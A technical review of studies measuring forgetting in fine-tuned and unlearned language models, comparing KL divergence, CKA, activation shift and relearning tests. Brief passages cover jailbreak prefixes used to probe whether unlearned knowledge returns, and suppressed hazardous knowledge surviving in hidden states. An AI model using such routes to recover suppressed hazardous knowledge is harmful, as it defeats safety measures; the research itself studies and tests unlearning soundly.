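The curve relating activation shift to forgetting was different for each training method. For example, if forgetting equaled the shift under RL and three times the shift under SFT, shifts of 1, 2 and 3 would correspond to forgetting of 1, 2 and 3 under RL and 3, 6 and 9 under SFT. The shift would predict forgetting perfectly within either method, but the best single curve fitted to all six points would have an $R^2$ of only 0.36.

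The low scores in the table therefore show that activation shift is a poor way to compare models trained by different methods. It might still be useful to a developer who always uses the same method, but we can't tell from the table, which gives no separate fit for each method.

A short calculation suggests why KL might do better. Suppose an edit leaves the output head alone and moves the final activation by a small vector $\delta$. Then

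$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = \sum_t p_0(t)\,(h_t-\bar h)(h_t-\bar h)^\top ,$$

where $h_t$ is the head's vector for token *t* and $\bar h$ is the average of these vectors, weighted by the original probabilities. This has the form of a squared Mahalanobis distance, with $F$ in place of $\Sigma^{-1}$. KL therefore weights directions by how strongly the head responds to them, which neither the L2 shift nor Mahalanobis distance does. To this order of approximation, forward and reverse KL are equal, which fits their similar scores in the table.

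KL also includes the effect of changes in the output layer, which a shift in the hidden activations does not measure. None of this explains why KL on digits should track lost capability on clothing, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism for it.

Measures of weight change can also mislead because of rounding. Earlier research had found that RL changes only a small fraction of a model's weights, which looked like a possible explanation for its mild side effects. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the sparsity in their own runs came from a 16-bit number format that rounds very small updates away. With 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically but the updates were no longer sparse.

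### KL alone on language models

The table covers only the small image network. For language models, Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. Forward KL predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.71. They didn't report fits for the other measures, so we can't tell from this experiment whether KL outperforms activation shift on a language model. Neither experiment included CKA, Mahalanobis distance or a probe.

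Shenfeld and colleagues blame the weaker fit on noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the fit's errors average zero. But this is true of any least-squares curve with a constant term, so it doesn't show whether the errors come from noise or from a real influence that KL doesn't capture.

A separate comparison in the same paper used CKNNA, a relative of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both models. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, CKNNA was 0.94 between the original model and an RL-trained version, and 0.56 between the original and an SFT-trained version that was about as accurate on the new task. The SFT model, which forgot more, had also changed its representations more on these texts, which were unrelated to the training. This is encouraging for geometric measures, but knowing which model had been through SFT would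 have given the same ranking, and a comparison of two training methods can't show whether CKNNA would rank many runs correctly.

### A weaker result in eighteen runs

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the KL result on two other small language models and found a much looser relationship. They trained each model on instruction following, MMLU questions or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They used three training methods, which were SFT on answers from a much larger Llama model, self-SFT on the original model's own correct answers, and RL. They estimated forward KL from 100 test examples. The drop is the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on tasks other than the one trained.

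| Model and method | Instructions: KL | Drop | MMLU: KL | Drop | Countdown: KL | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, self-SFT | 52.4 | 6.9 | 39.3 | 34.6 | 796.7 | 25.3 |
| Llama 1B, SFT | 61.1 | 26.2 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 1254.7 | 24.2 |
| Llama 1B, RL | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, self-SFT | 25.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 14.0 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT | 47.8 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
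| Qwen 1.5B, RL | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

The correlation between KL and the drop is 0.52, so a straight-line fit has an $R^2$ of 0.27. This is far weaker than the quadratic fits in *RL's Razor*, though the two aren't strictly comparable.

Part of the problem is that KL's scale differs between tasks. RL on Countdown gave the Llama model a KL of 70.6 and no capability loss, while self-SFT on MMLU gave it a KL of 39.3 and a loss of 34.6 points. Values in the hundreds suggest that the calculation sums KL over whole responses, in which case longer responses would raise it. Within the instruction-following task, ranking the six runs by KL gives the same order as ranking them by capability loss. The rank correlation is lower for MMLU (0.66) and Countdown (0.49).

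KL separates RL from SFT much better than it separates SFT from self-SFT. In four of the six comparisons between SFT and self-SFT, the model with the larger KL forgot less, which is why Chen and colleagues say the relationship between KL and forgetting isn't always monotonic.

Across these runs, whether a model went through RL or one of the two forms of SFT accounts for 53% of the variation in the drop, about twice as much as KL. The KL estimates may be noisy, and eighteen runs are few, but a developer choosing between these models could have predicted the drop better from the training method than from KL.

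Chen and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to training the model on data it generates itself. They found that SFT also caused little forgetting if the model generated fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data. Removing RL's usual KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following.

### The case for geometry

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *PEFT-Arena* that forgetting is associated with damage to the relations between examples, and that how far the activations move is by itself a poor predictor of forgetting. A rotation, for instance, moves the activations but leaves those relations intact.

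Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics or medicine, using full fine-tuning and several methods that need fewer computing resources. They measured forgetting as the drop in average score on three general benchmarks, which test instruction following, factual questions and reasoning. They also used questions from these benchmarks as the reference inputs and compared the activations at eight places in the network. Their Procrustes residual is the Procrustes distance divided by the size of the original table. Gram distortion measures how much the cosine similarities between examples have changed.

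| Measure | Pearson correlation with forgetting | Rank correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | −0.761 | −0.711 |
| Procrustes residual | 0.711 | 0.568 |
| Gram distortion | 0.485 | 0.361 |

The correlations come from 20 fine-tuned models. CKA's is negative because a higher score means greater similarity. All three correlations have the expected sign, and CKA tracks lost capability best, even though it is nearly insensitive to changes in low-variance directions. This suggests that the damage in these models extended to high-variance directions.

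Averages by method show where the correlations come from. Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) multiplies weight matrices by rotations. PiSSA is a variant of LoRA that starts from the largest components of the weight matrices, and MiLoRA is a variant that starts from the smallest.

| Method | Procrustes residual | CKA | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFT | 0.128 | 0.934 | 7.8 |
| LoRA | 0.181 | 0.856 | 16.0 |
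| MiLoRA | 0.164 | 0.865 | 16.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.164 | 0.865 | 17.3 |
| PiSSA | 0.438 | 0.440 | 34.6 |

Both measures identify the best and worst methods but don't correctly rank the three in between. Of those three, LoRA has the most distortion and the least forgetting, though the differences are small. The Procrustes residual's lower rank correlation also suggests that a few extreme models, probably those trained with PiSSA, strengthen its Pearson correlation.

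This is evidence that changes in representation geometry accompany forgetting. Huang and colleagues measured both on the finished models, so they didn't test whether geometry can predict forgetting in advance. Their three measures also don't include KL, so the results don't show whether geometry tracks forgetting better than behavioural metrics do. Using the benchmark questions as reference inputs limits the method's practical value, because a developer who has them could grade the edited model's answers instead. A stronger test would compute the distances on unrelated text, as Shenfeld and colleagues did with Wikipedia.

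Pooling training methods also inflated the correlation for one of the paper's measures of weight change, which records how jaggedly the edited weights line up with the original weights' main directions. Its rank correlation with forgetting was 0.557 across 88 checkpoints that included both SFT and RL, but 0.329 across the 76 SFT checkpoints alone. Much of the pooled correlation therefore came from differences between SFT and RL.

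Huang and colleagues also have some experimental evidence, from a Qwen model fine-tuned on mathematics with OFT. Fine-tuning raised its mathematics score from 35.3 to 46.9 and lowered its general score from 47.0 to 44.4. When they scaled the fine-tuning edit down to 0.4 of its full strength, the model scored 48.1 in mathematics and 47.5 in general ability, better than the fully fine-tuned model on both.

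How they undid the edit also mattered. At a strength of 0.3, reducing the angle of the rotations gave a general score of 48.6 and a mathematics score of 45.8, while linearly averaging the original and edited weights gave 43.9 on both. This fits the idea that the kind of movement matters as well as the amount. But both procedures change the outputs along with the activations, so the comparison doesn't establish that geometry is the cause. The shape penalty that Lin and Sun added to training tests this more directly, though its results were uneven.

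### Measurements taken before the next training stage

Developers often train a model in several stages, and a measurement taken after one stage can serve as a forecast for the next. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, propose that each stage may squeeze a model's activations into fewer directions and make the next task harder to learn. Their main measure is the effective rank,

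$$\frac{1}{d}\exp\!\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along principal component *i*. It is 1 when the variance is spread evenly over all *d* directions and $1/d$ when a single direction holds all of it.

In the sequence reported in detail, a model went through general instruction, mathematics, code and safety training, and its effective rank fell from 0.74 to 0.58. After each stage, a copy of the model was given a fixed amount of training on a new task, and the score it reached fell from 71.0 to 60.7 over the sequence. The model's score on what it had just been trained to do rose from 54.2 to 70.1, so a developer who tracked only that score would have seen steady improvement.

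Liu, Chen and colleagues measured the activations before training on the new task, so effective rank could be used to predict the later score. The evidence that it does so is weak. Across the five checkpoints, effective rank correlates with the later score at 0.99, but the number of completed stages correlates with it at −0.99, so anything that changes steadily during training would look like a good predictor.

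In each of the four models one paper compares, a combined index of collapse ranks four kinds of training in exactly the reverse order of their later scores. But the order is the same in all four models, with code training the mildest and safety training the most severe, so the kind of training predicts the ranking of scores as well as the index does. The paper describes a regression that controls for current performance and the amount of training, which is the right way to settle this, but its main text gives no coefficients.

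Greater difficulty learning a new task is also different from forgetting existing abilities, since either can happen without the other.

CKA can help forecast, before any fine-tuning, which layers will matter most for the new task. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) measured how similar each layer's activations were to those of neighbouring layers in the original model. They then fine-tuned the model and restored small groups of layers to their original weights to see which restorations raised the loss on the new task most. In five chat models, layers less similar to their neighbours tended to matter more, with rank correlations between −0.51 and −0.97. In a base model without chat training, the correlations were between −0.31 and 0.15. This measure could help a researcher choose which layers to watch, but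 it doesn't predict which old abilities will suffer.

### Losses that an average hides

All these comparisons use benchmark scores as the ground truth for lost capability. If a benchmark misses real damage, a distance measure that correctly detects it will appear to have given a false alarm.

*CapTrack* shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. Thede and colleagues used 52 metrics to test what seven models can do, what they do by default and how reliably they follow a required procedure. After instruction fine-tuning on legal data, their Llama models declined by 4.3% on average in knowledge and basic skills, relative to the originals. Instruction following fell by 13.5%, the ability to track a conversation over several turns by 16.6%, and performance across languages by 29.4%. Answers also became 35.8% less verbose. A large distance between the original and edited models would look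 out of proportion to the 4.3% decline but reasonable given the larger changes.

The six benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used for language models cover knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and code. None is designed to test performance across languages or over several turns of conversation. The $R^2$ of 0.71 for KL describes only the kinds of forgetting those benchmarks detect, and the correlations in *PEFT-Arena* are limited in the same way. A distance might also track changes in refusals and other safety behaviour better or worse than it tracks these kinds of forgetting.

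Averages also hide losses within a single benchmark. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) tracks individual questions through training and defines forgetting, *F*, as the share that a model answered correctly before and incorrectly afterwards. Backward transfer, *B*, is the share that went from incorrect to correct. The change in accuracy is $B - F$. If a model forgets 120 of 1,000 questions and newly answers 110 others correctly, its accuracy drops by only one percentage point.

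Gains and losses are unlikely to cancel in a distance, because learning and forgetting both move activations and a distance is never negative. The distance in this example might well be large, and a researcher who compared it with average accuracy would conclude that the model had moved a lot for no reason. Comparing it with *F* would be fairer.

Fine-tuning often produces gains and losses that offset each other. Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models on 12 benchmarks, divided into about 100 subjects. Instruction tuning improved performance in mathematics but reduced it in other subjects, most of all in culture and general knowledge. Larger models tended to forget less.

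Some of the flips come from guessing. On a question with four options, a model may guess correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards without any change in what it knows. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the *k* options at random. If its accuracy is $a_0$ before training and $a_1$ afterwards, they subtract

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_0}{k-1}\,(1-a_1)$$

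from *F*. The first factor is the share of questions that the model got right by luck, and the second is its error rate after training.

In the paper's example, accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and *F* is 10%. The formula subtracts 2 points for lucky guesses, which leaves 8%, although the paper gives the result as about 6%. The correction is probably too small anyway, because it applies the overall error rate of 30% to questions on which the model had been guessing. A model that is still guessing on those questions would get 75% of them wrong, so luck would account for 5 of the 10 points.

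When a model generates its words partly at random, as in this study, its answers also vary from run to run, so the paper recommends averaging over several runs. A researcher could also run the original model twice and count how many answers flip without any training.

A benchmark can also exaggerate a loss. In WinoGrande, a model chooses which of two options completes a sentence. Huang and colleagues found that a fully fine-tuned Llama model scored 57.0% on it after RL on mathematics but 12.7% after SFT. Its MMLU scores were much closer, at 62.4% and 59.8%. A model that had forgotten the answers could still score about 50% on WinoGrande by guessing, so most of the gap probably comes from replies that don't clearly choose either option. Harmon and colleagues saw similar failures when they read individual answers. Some code models answered a factual question and then kept writing code, which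 made the answer hard to extract.

These failures matter to users, but a distance measured while the model reads the question may not reflect faults in how it later phrases the answer. Whether this is a shortcoming depends on whether the researcher wants to detect only lost knowledge or any worsening in behaviour.

Noise in benchmark scores limits how well any measure can predict them. If half of the variance in scores between runs is random, even a perfect measure of the real loss will have an $R^2$ of only about 0.5. A low correlation could therefore mean that the measure is poor or that the scores are noisy, and researchers cannot tell which without estimating how repeatable the scores are.

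### Mahalanobis distance and probes

None of these studies tests whether Mahalanobis distance or probe accuracy predicts lost capability across fine-tuning runs, so they provide no evidence that either measure tracks forgetting better or worse than KL, CKA or the plain activation shift. Other studies may have tested this.

Liu, Chen and colleagues come closest to making this comparison with a probe. They use a linear probe to check how well a model's activations separate subjects such as mathematics and code, but the regression they describe doesn't include the probe's accuracy as a predictor.

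The indirect evidence on Mahalanobis distance is mixed. CKA did best in *PEFT-Arena*, which is mildly discouraging because Mahalanobis distance weights directions in the opposite way. But the plain L2 shift did poorly in *RL's Razor*, and the formula for KL suggests that weighting the directions differently could help. Experiments are needed to show whether the right weights resemble $\Sigma^{-1}$.

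Starting with the digit experiment would take little compute, because its hidden layers have only 512 and 256 units and so the covariance matrices are small. A researcher could compute Mahalanobis distance for every run on digits and clothing separately. They would need to fit the results for each training method as well as for all methods pooled, since pooling made the activation shift look so weak.

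## Before-and-after studies of unlearning: when outputs collapse and representations do not

Unlearning can reduce a model's accuracy almost to zero, but brief further training sometimes restores nearly all of it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu and colleagues argue that changes in the model's representations can show whether knowledge is gone or only suppressed, which accuracy can't.

### Four kinds of forgetting

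Xu and colleagues classify each outcome by two tests. Forgetting is catastrophic if accuracy falls sharply on the retain set as well as the forget set. It is reversible if relearning brings forget-set accuracy back to about where it started.

| | Relearning restores forget-set accuracy | Relearning doesn't restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Retain set nearly unharmed | Reversible, non-catastrophic: the knowledge was only suppressed | Irreversible, non-catastrophic: the goal of unlearning |
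| Retain set collapses too | Reversible, catastrophic: a broken model that training can repair | Irreversible, catastrophic: a ruined model |

The boundaries are loose. The paper gives no numerical thresholds and notes that they would depend on the method and the task.

To test whether unlearning could be reversed, the researchers briefly fine-tuned each unlearned model on text from the forget set, the retain set or unrelated material, using no more text than the forget set contained. In the main experiments, they trained Yi-6B to unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code, and Qwen2.5-7B to unlearn mathematics problems. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent, with or without a term protecting the retain set; negative preference optimization (NPO), which penalises outputs that match the forget set; and training on random labels.

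After a single unlearning request, gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to between 58.2% and 65.4%, depending on the learning rate. Retain-set accuracy fell from 65.5% to between 49.5% and 54.0%. Xu and colleagues call this regime non-catastrophic and report a retain-set loss of 2–5%, which fits their milder methods but not gradient ascent. CKA between the unlearned and original models stayed close to 1. This is weak evidence that the knowledge survived, because CKA can stay near 1 even after most of a layer's components are gone. Relearning gives better evidence, since it restored forget-set accuracy to about 77% for two of the methods.

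### A hundred requests in a row

The damage was far greater when Yi-6B received 100 requests, each applied to the model left by the previous one. These results are for gradient ascent with relearning on the forget set, averaged over four random seeds. Distance is the mean PCA distance from the original model, which measures how far the average activation has moved along the first two principal components.

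| Learning rate | Stage | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Distance, forget set | Distance, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | original | 78.9 | 65.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | unlearned | 16.8 | 14.4 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | relearned | 80.8 | 65.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | unlearned | 9.1 | 6.2 | 11.5 | 8.8 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | relearned | 80.0 | 65.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | unlearned | 0.05 | 0.0 | 133.2 | 121.5 |
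| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | relearned | 2.1 | 1.8 | 104.6 | 95.3 |

All three unlearned models were useless, but with relearning two recovered completely and the third hardly recovered at all. The distance in representation space, measured before relearning, already distinguished the two that recovered from the third. On the forget set, its 95% confidence interval was 2 to 21 at the middle learning rate and 60 to 206 at the highest.

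Training on random labels shows the weakness of output measures even more clearly. Forget-set accuracy was 0.1% and perplexity about 57,000 after training at the middle rate, compared with 0.0% and about 64,000 at the highest rate. After relearning, the first model scored 80.8% and the second 4.3%. The accuracy and perplexity measured before relearning did not usefully predict this difference.

Relearning on the forget set teaches the model the same material again, so recovery doesn't prove that the model had kept the knowledge. One relearned model reached 83.8% accuracy, well above the original. Relearning on other texts is a stricter test. Xu and colleagues raised a Yi-6B model's forget-set accuracy from zero to 75.9% by training on retain-set texts, and from zero to 65.7% by training on unrelated texts. Those texts can't have retaught the abstracts in the forget set, but they may have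 restored a general ability to predict text, which accounts for much of the accuracy on any document.

The collapse still left the model broken for anyone using it. Xu and colleagues tried to restore accuracy in the same kind of model without further training, by compressing its weights to 4 bits, rephrasing the prompts, adding a jailbreak prefix or supplying five worked examples. Accuracy never exceeded 0.03%. It was therefore the right measure of the model's present condition, while the distance is relevant to how easily a developer could repair it.

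### Why outputs can collapse first

Xu and colleagues explain the mismatch by how sensitive outputs are to small changes near the end of the network. Suppose the correct token's raw score is 0.5 above the runner-up's. An edit that lowers the correct token's score by 0.3 and raises the runner-up's by 0.3 makes the answer wrong. If this happens on most tokens, accuracy collapses even though the model's internal representations have changed little.

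They also model unlearning as a small change $E_i$ to the weights of each layer *i*. The change in the output is then a sum of the effects of single layers and of combinations of layers:

$$\tilde f(x) - f(x) \approx \sum_i (\text{effect of } E_i) + \sum_{i<j} (\text{joint effect of } E_i \text{ and } E_j) + \dots$$

Suppose each of 32 layers contributes a relative change of 0.001. The single-layer effects add up to 0.032, and the joint effects of the 496 pairs of layers add up to about 0.0005. If each change is ten times larger, the single-layer total grows tenfold to 0.32, while the pair total grows a hundredfold to about 0.05. Xu and colleagues suggest that forgetting becomes irreversible when these joint effects accumulate.

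This account is plausible, but the experiments don't separate it from other explanations. Gradient ascent could change the whole network, and an average over layers can't show whether the last few were responsible. Large joint effects may also be reversible. A developer could test the explanation by restoring the original last layers in the unlearned model and checking whether accuracy returns. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) describes another suitable tool, which applies the output head directly to activations from earlier layers. If the correct tokens are still likely there, the later layers are suppressing them.

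### Does the distance predict recovery?

Xu and colleagues conclude that a large distance before relearning predicts poor recovery. The Yi-6B table is weak support because it covers only one method at three settings, and the learning rate predicts recovery in those settings just as well. The number of requests also matters, since gradient ascent at the highest learning rate but with only 6 requests left a model that relearned to 70.5%. A developer knows the learning rate and the number of requests without measuring any activations.

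The paper's appendix allows harder tests. These are its results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same task:

| Method | Learning rate | Forget accuracy, unlearned (%) | Distance, forget set | Forget accuracy, relearned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1.79 | 73.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0 | 2.56 | 77.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0 | 33.85 | 0.2 |
| NPO | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 71.9 | 0.31 | 77.2 |
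| NPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 70.3 | 0.49 | 80.1 |
| NPO | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 20.6 | 1.26 | 43.6 |

Within each method, the run that failed to recover had the largest distance. Across methods, however, an NPO run with a distance of 1.26 recovered poorly, while a gradient ascent run with a distance of 2.56 recovered fully. The learning rate therefore separates the six runs by recovery, but no single distance threshold does. Thresholds also don't transfer between models. In another run, Yi-6B recovered fully from a distance of 31.7, nearly as large as the 33.85 from which Llama didn't recover.

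Another appendix table covers RMU and three other methods (UnDIAL, AltPO and PDU) at three learning rates. At the highest rate, relearned accuracy fell as distance rose, as expected. The four distances were 24.7, 31.8, 40.3 and 45.7, and the relearned accuracies were 61.3%, 52.4%, 45.5% and 41.2%. This is the paper's best evidence that distance carries information beyond the learning rate, although forget-set accuracy before relearning gives the same order (7.9%, 4.8%, 2.3% and 1.6%). Over all twelve runs, both measures have a rank correlation with relearned accuracy of 0.92 in absolute value, calculated from the table. Distance therefore adds the most information when forget-set accuracy is already as low as it can go, as it was under gradient ascent.

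The relearning procedure may also have caused some of the failures. One Yi-6B model was unlearned by gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set. After 6 requests at the highest learning rate, it still had a forget-set accuracy of 77.0% and scored 37.8% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Relearning lowered these scores to 61.6% and 7.3%. The tables list each relearning run under the learning rate of the preceding unlearning, and the paper gives no separate rate for relearning. If relearning used the same high rate, it could have caused some of the "irreversible" loss. Trying several relearning rates on each model would settle this.

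The distance works better for tracking recovery as it happens. In the experiment with three kinds of relearning text, Xu and colleagues measured accuracy and distance after training on four amounts of each kind. Across those twelve stages, the rank correlation between accuracy and distance is −0.99. A partly repaired model at a given distance had about the same accuracy regardless of which kind of text repaired it. But the experiment covers only one model recovering from one edit, and it measured distance and accuracy at the same time, so it doesn't show that distance can forecast later accuracy.

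### Lasting loss with less damage

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues never saw the ideal outcome, a lasting loss of performance on the forget set alone. Retraining on even a tenth of the forget set restored most of the lost performance. They came closer to the ideal when they combined WAGLE, a method that updates only the most influential weights, with gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set.

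In one run with 50 requests, Yi-6B's forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and relearning on half as much retain-set text raised it only to 46.9%. Retain-set accuracy fell from 65.5% to 55.9% and recovered to 58.3%. After a harsher run, forget-set accuracy was 27.8% and retain-set accuracy was 51.4%. Relearning on unrelated text raised them to 31.5% and 53.5%. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B showed a similar pattern.

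Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and "seemingly" is needed because they tested relearning only on retain-set or unrelated text, not on the forget set, which had worked best in their other experiments. The drop of 10 to 14 points on the retain set is also a substantial side effect.

The distances reflect how targeted the edit was. In the harsher run, the distance was 26.0 on the forget set and 8.4 on the retain set, whereas gradient ascent moved both by similar amounts. But the distances don't show whether the loss will last. The first WAGLE run had a forget-set distance of 11.8, almost the same as the 11.5 for gradient ascent, after which the model recovered completely. Part of the difference in recovery probably comes from the relearning text, which can't affect a distance measured before relearning.

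### What the distance is measured from

All of these distances use the original model as their reference. This is a flaw because a developer who leaves the model unchanged gets a perfect result on the retain set, with a distance of zero and a CKA of 1.

The alternative is to measure distances from a retrained model. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", argues that a model's failure on forget-set questions doesn't establish unlearning without this comparison. A model may fail them because it has learned to block the answers.

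Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, give an extreme example. They froze all of an image classifier except its last layer, then trained that layer to imitate the original outputs with one class ruled out, which took 6.2 seconds. Every activation before the last layer therefore stayed identical to the original's. The method still ranked first of six on a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from the outputs whether an image was in the training data, and second on similarity of outputs to the retrained model.

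They then attached new last layers to several unlearned networks and trained them on 2% of the data, in effect fitting new probes. Some networks regained more than 82% accuracy on the forgotten class. The retrained network, which had never seen that class before, reached at most 41%. Accuracy up to that level could therefore come from features learned on other classes, so accuracy above zero is not enough to show leftover knowledge.

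#### A test with 100 forgotten classes

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, made the comparison on a larger scale, with a network that had to forget 100 of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet picture collection. Their output score multiplies together four measures of how close the edited model's accuracy is to the retrained model's, so 1 is a perfect match. They computed CKA on three other picture collections, and also tested whether the nearest neighbours of a picture in representation space belonged to the same class. These are some of their results on one of the collections, DomainNet:

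| Model | Output score | CKA with retrained model (%) | Nearest-neighbour accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 81.8 | 84.0 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 100 | 82.0 |
| DUCK | 0.96 | 84.9 | 82.5 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.94 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 0.92 | 76.1 | 80.1 |
| SCAR | 0.87 | 58.8 | 83.1 |
| SCRUB | 0.80 | 52.8 | 80.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 10.2 | 42.2 |

Pseudo-labelling gives each forgotten picture the label of the most likely remaining class, and DUCK moves the picture's representation towards the nearest wrong class. Both almost match the retrained model's accuracy, but all nine methods that Kim and colleagues tested left the network's representations closer to the original's than to the retrained model's. When they let several of the methods change only the last layer, the resulting networks had similar representations and did nearly as well on outputs.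 They conclude that the methods work mainly by changing that layer.

Comparison with a retrained model also gives a high score to the original model, before any unlearning. The original has a CKA of 81.8% with the retrained model. Only DUCK and pseudo-labelling improve on the original, and they do so in all three collections. Kim and colleagues combine CKA and nearest-neighbour accuracy into one representation score, which is 0.85 for DUCK and 0.84 for pseudo-labelling. The original would score 0.81 by the same formula, as good as or better than the other seven methods.

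They attribute this to the similar classes that remain after 100 random ones are removed. In a harder version, they removed the classes most similar to those in the test collection. As the number of removed classes rose from 100 to 300, the output scores for these two methods stayed high while the representation scores fell.

The comparison with the original needs care because an edited network shares its starting weights with the original, and a retrained network may not. Two networks retrained on the same data from different seeds would also have a CKA below 100%, so their similarity to each other would be a fairer upper limit. To address the same problem, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends checking whether the remaining difference from a retrained model is random or structured.

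A low CKA with the retrained model does not always mean lost capability. SCAR's CKA with the retrained model is 23 points lower than the original model's, but its nearest-neighbour accuracy is higher than the retrained model's and within a point of the original's. But under gradient ascent, similarity and accuracy both collapsed.

#### Very small differences

Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, compared edited and retrained networks record by record. They used ten tables of data, on subjects such as income and heart disease, and small networks with 128 units in the last hidden layer. The original and retrained networks started from the same random seed to keep their coordinates comparable. If $s(x)$ is the cosine similarity between the edited and retrained networks' activations for record *x*, their main measure is

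$$M_2 = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in D_f} s(x) - \operatorname{median}_{x \in D_r} s(x),$$

where $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ the retain set. A negative value means that forgotten records match the retrained network less well than retained ones do.

Four unlearning methods passed the usual output tests on average when used to make a model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the records. $M_2$ was negative in all twelve combinations of method and percentage, and significantly so in ten. A fifth method gave the same result.

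The gaps are tiny, however, from about −0.0008 to −0.0047 on a scale where 1 means identical directions. They also depend on using the retain-set median. If the mean is used instead, five of the twelve gaps change sign, including one method's gap at 1%, which goes from −0.0011 to slightly above zero. The number of gaps that are significant on a second statistical test also drops from twelve to three. Cosma and Finke found no way to exploit these traces through the outputs. Their results show that output tests can miss a difference, but it may be too small to matter.

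They also propose a measure, $M_4$, that needs no retrained model. It takes each forgotten record's similarity to its nearest retained record and ranks it against the same similarity for retained records. A record that blends in with the retained ones should score about 0.5. In a network trained to classify gender from photographs, the photographs of people chosen for removal scored 0.94, 0.77 and 0.73 at the three forget-set sizes before unlearning. None of the unlearning methods brought the score to 0.5, and one overshot to 0.24.

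That looks like a much stronger signal, but 0.5 may be the wrong target. On the tabular data, scores for retrained networks differed from 0.5 in much the same way as scores for unlearned ones. Cosma and Finke attribute this to the data's geometry. Interpreting the score of 0.94 therefore requires a retrained model for comparison, although $M_4$ was meant to avoid the need for one.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, retraining took about 78 hours, compared with half an hour for pseudo-labelling. Cosma and Finke recommend $M_2$ for occasional audits and rule it out for very large models.

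### When the distance is a training target

A distance stops being independent evidence once training has minimised it. The clearest case is RMU, the method behind several of the unlearned models in earlier sections. Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss as

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f} \lVert h(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r} \lVert h(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2 .$$

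Here $h_0(x)$ and $h(x)$ are the original and edited models' activations for text *x* at one chosen layer, *u* is a fixed random direction, and *c* sets how far to push the activations along *u*. The second term is the squared activation shift on the retain set.

Doubling α would normally make the retain-set shift smaller, whether or not it protected anything else. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes variants of RMU that choose the target for hazardous text differently, for example by scaling it to the length of the original activations. This does not make the retain-set shift more informative.

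Xu and colleagues compared RMU with AltPO, which trains on preferred and rejected answers instead of activations. At the middle learning rate, RMU moved the retain set's representations less than AltPO did (a distance of 3.8 compared with 4.2) but left retain-set accuracy lower (38.5% compared with 43.1%). This hints that a smaller distance doesn't always mean less damage. However, it is one pair of runs with similar distances, so it may be chance.

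Behavioural metrics and probes have the same weakness. Some versions of gradient ascent and NPO penalise KL divergence on the retain set, so a low KL on those texts is also something the model was trained to produce. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that hidden states still contained supposedly forgotten information on three language-model benchmarks, even when output tests indicated success. Its remedy trains the model to defeat a probe, so that probe's failure afterwards isn't independent evidence of forgetting. A researcher would need a new probe, preferably of a different kind.

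The retain-set shift is more useful when researchers measure it at layers or on kinds of text where training did not control it. RMU's usual retain set, Wikipedia, contains few requests addressed to an assistant.

### Other behaviours can change anyway

In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show how much can change despite the penalty. They kept RMU's retain term but replaced its random target with a chosen direction. To find a direction for refusal, they trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless instructions. They then unlearned hazardous biology and computer-security knowledge by adding this direction to the activations on the forget set.

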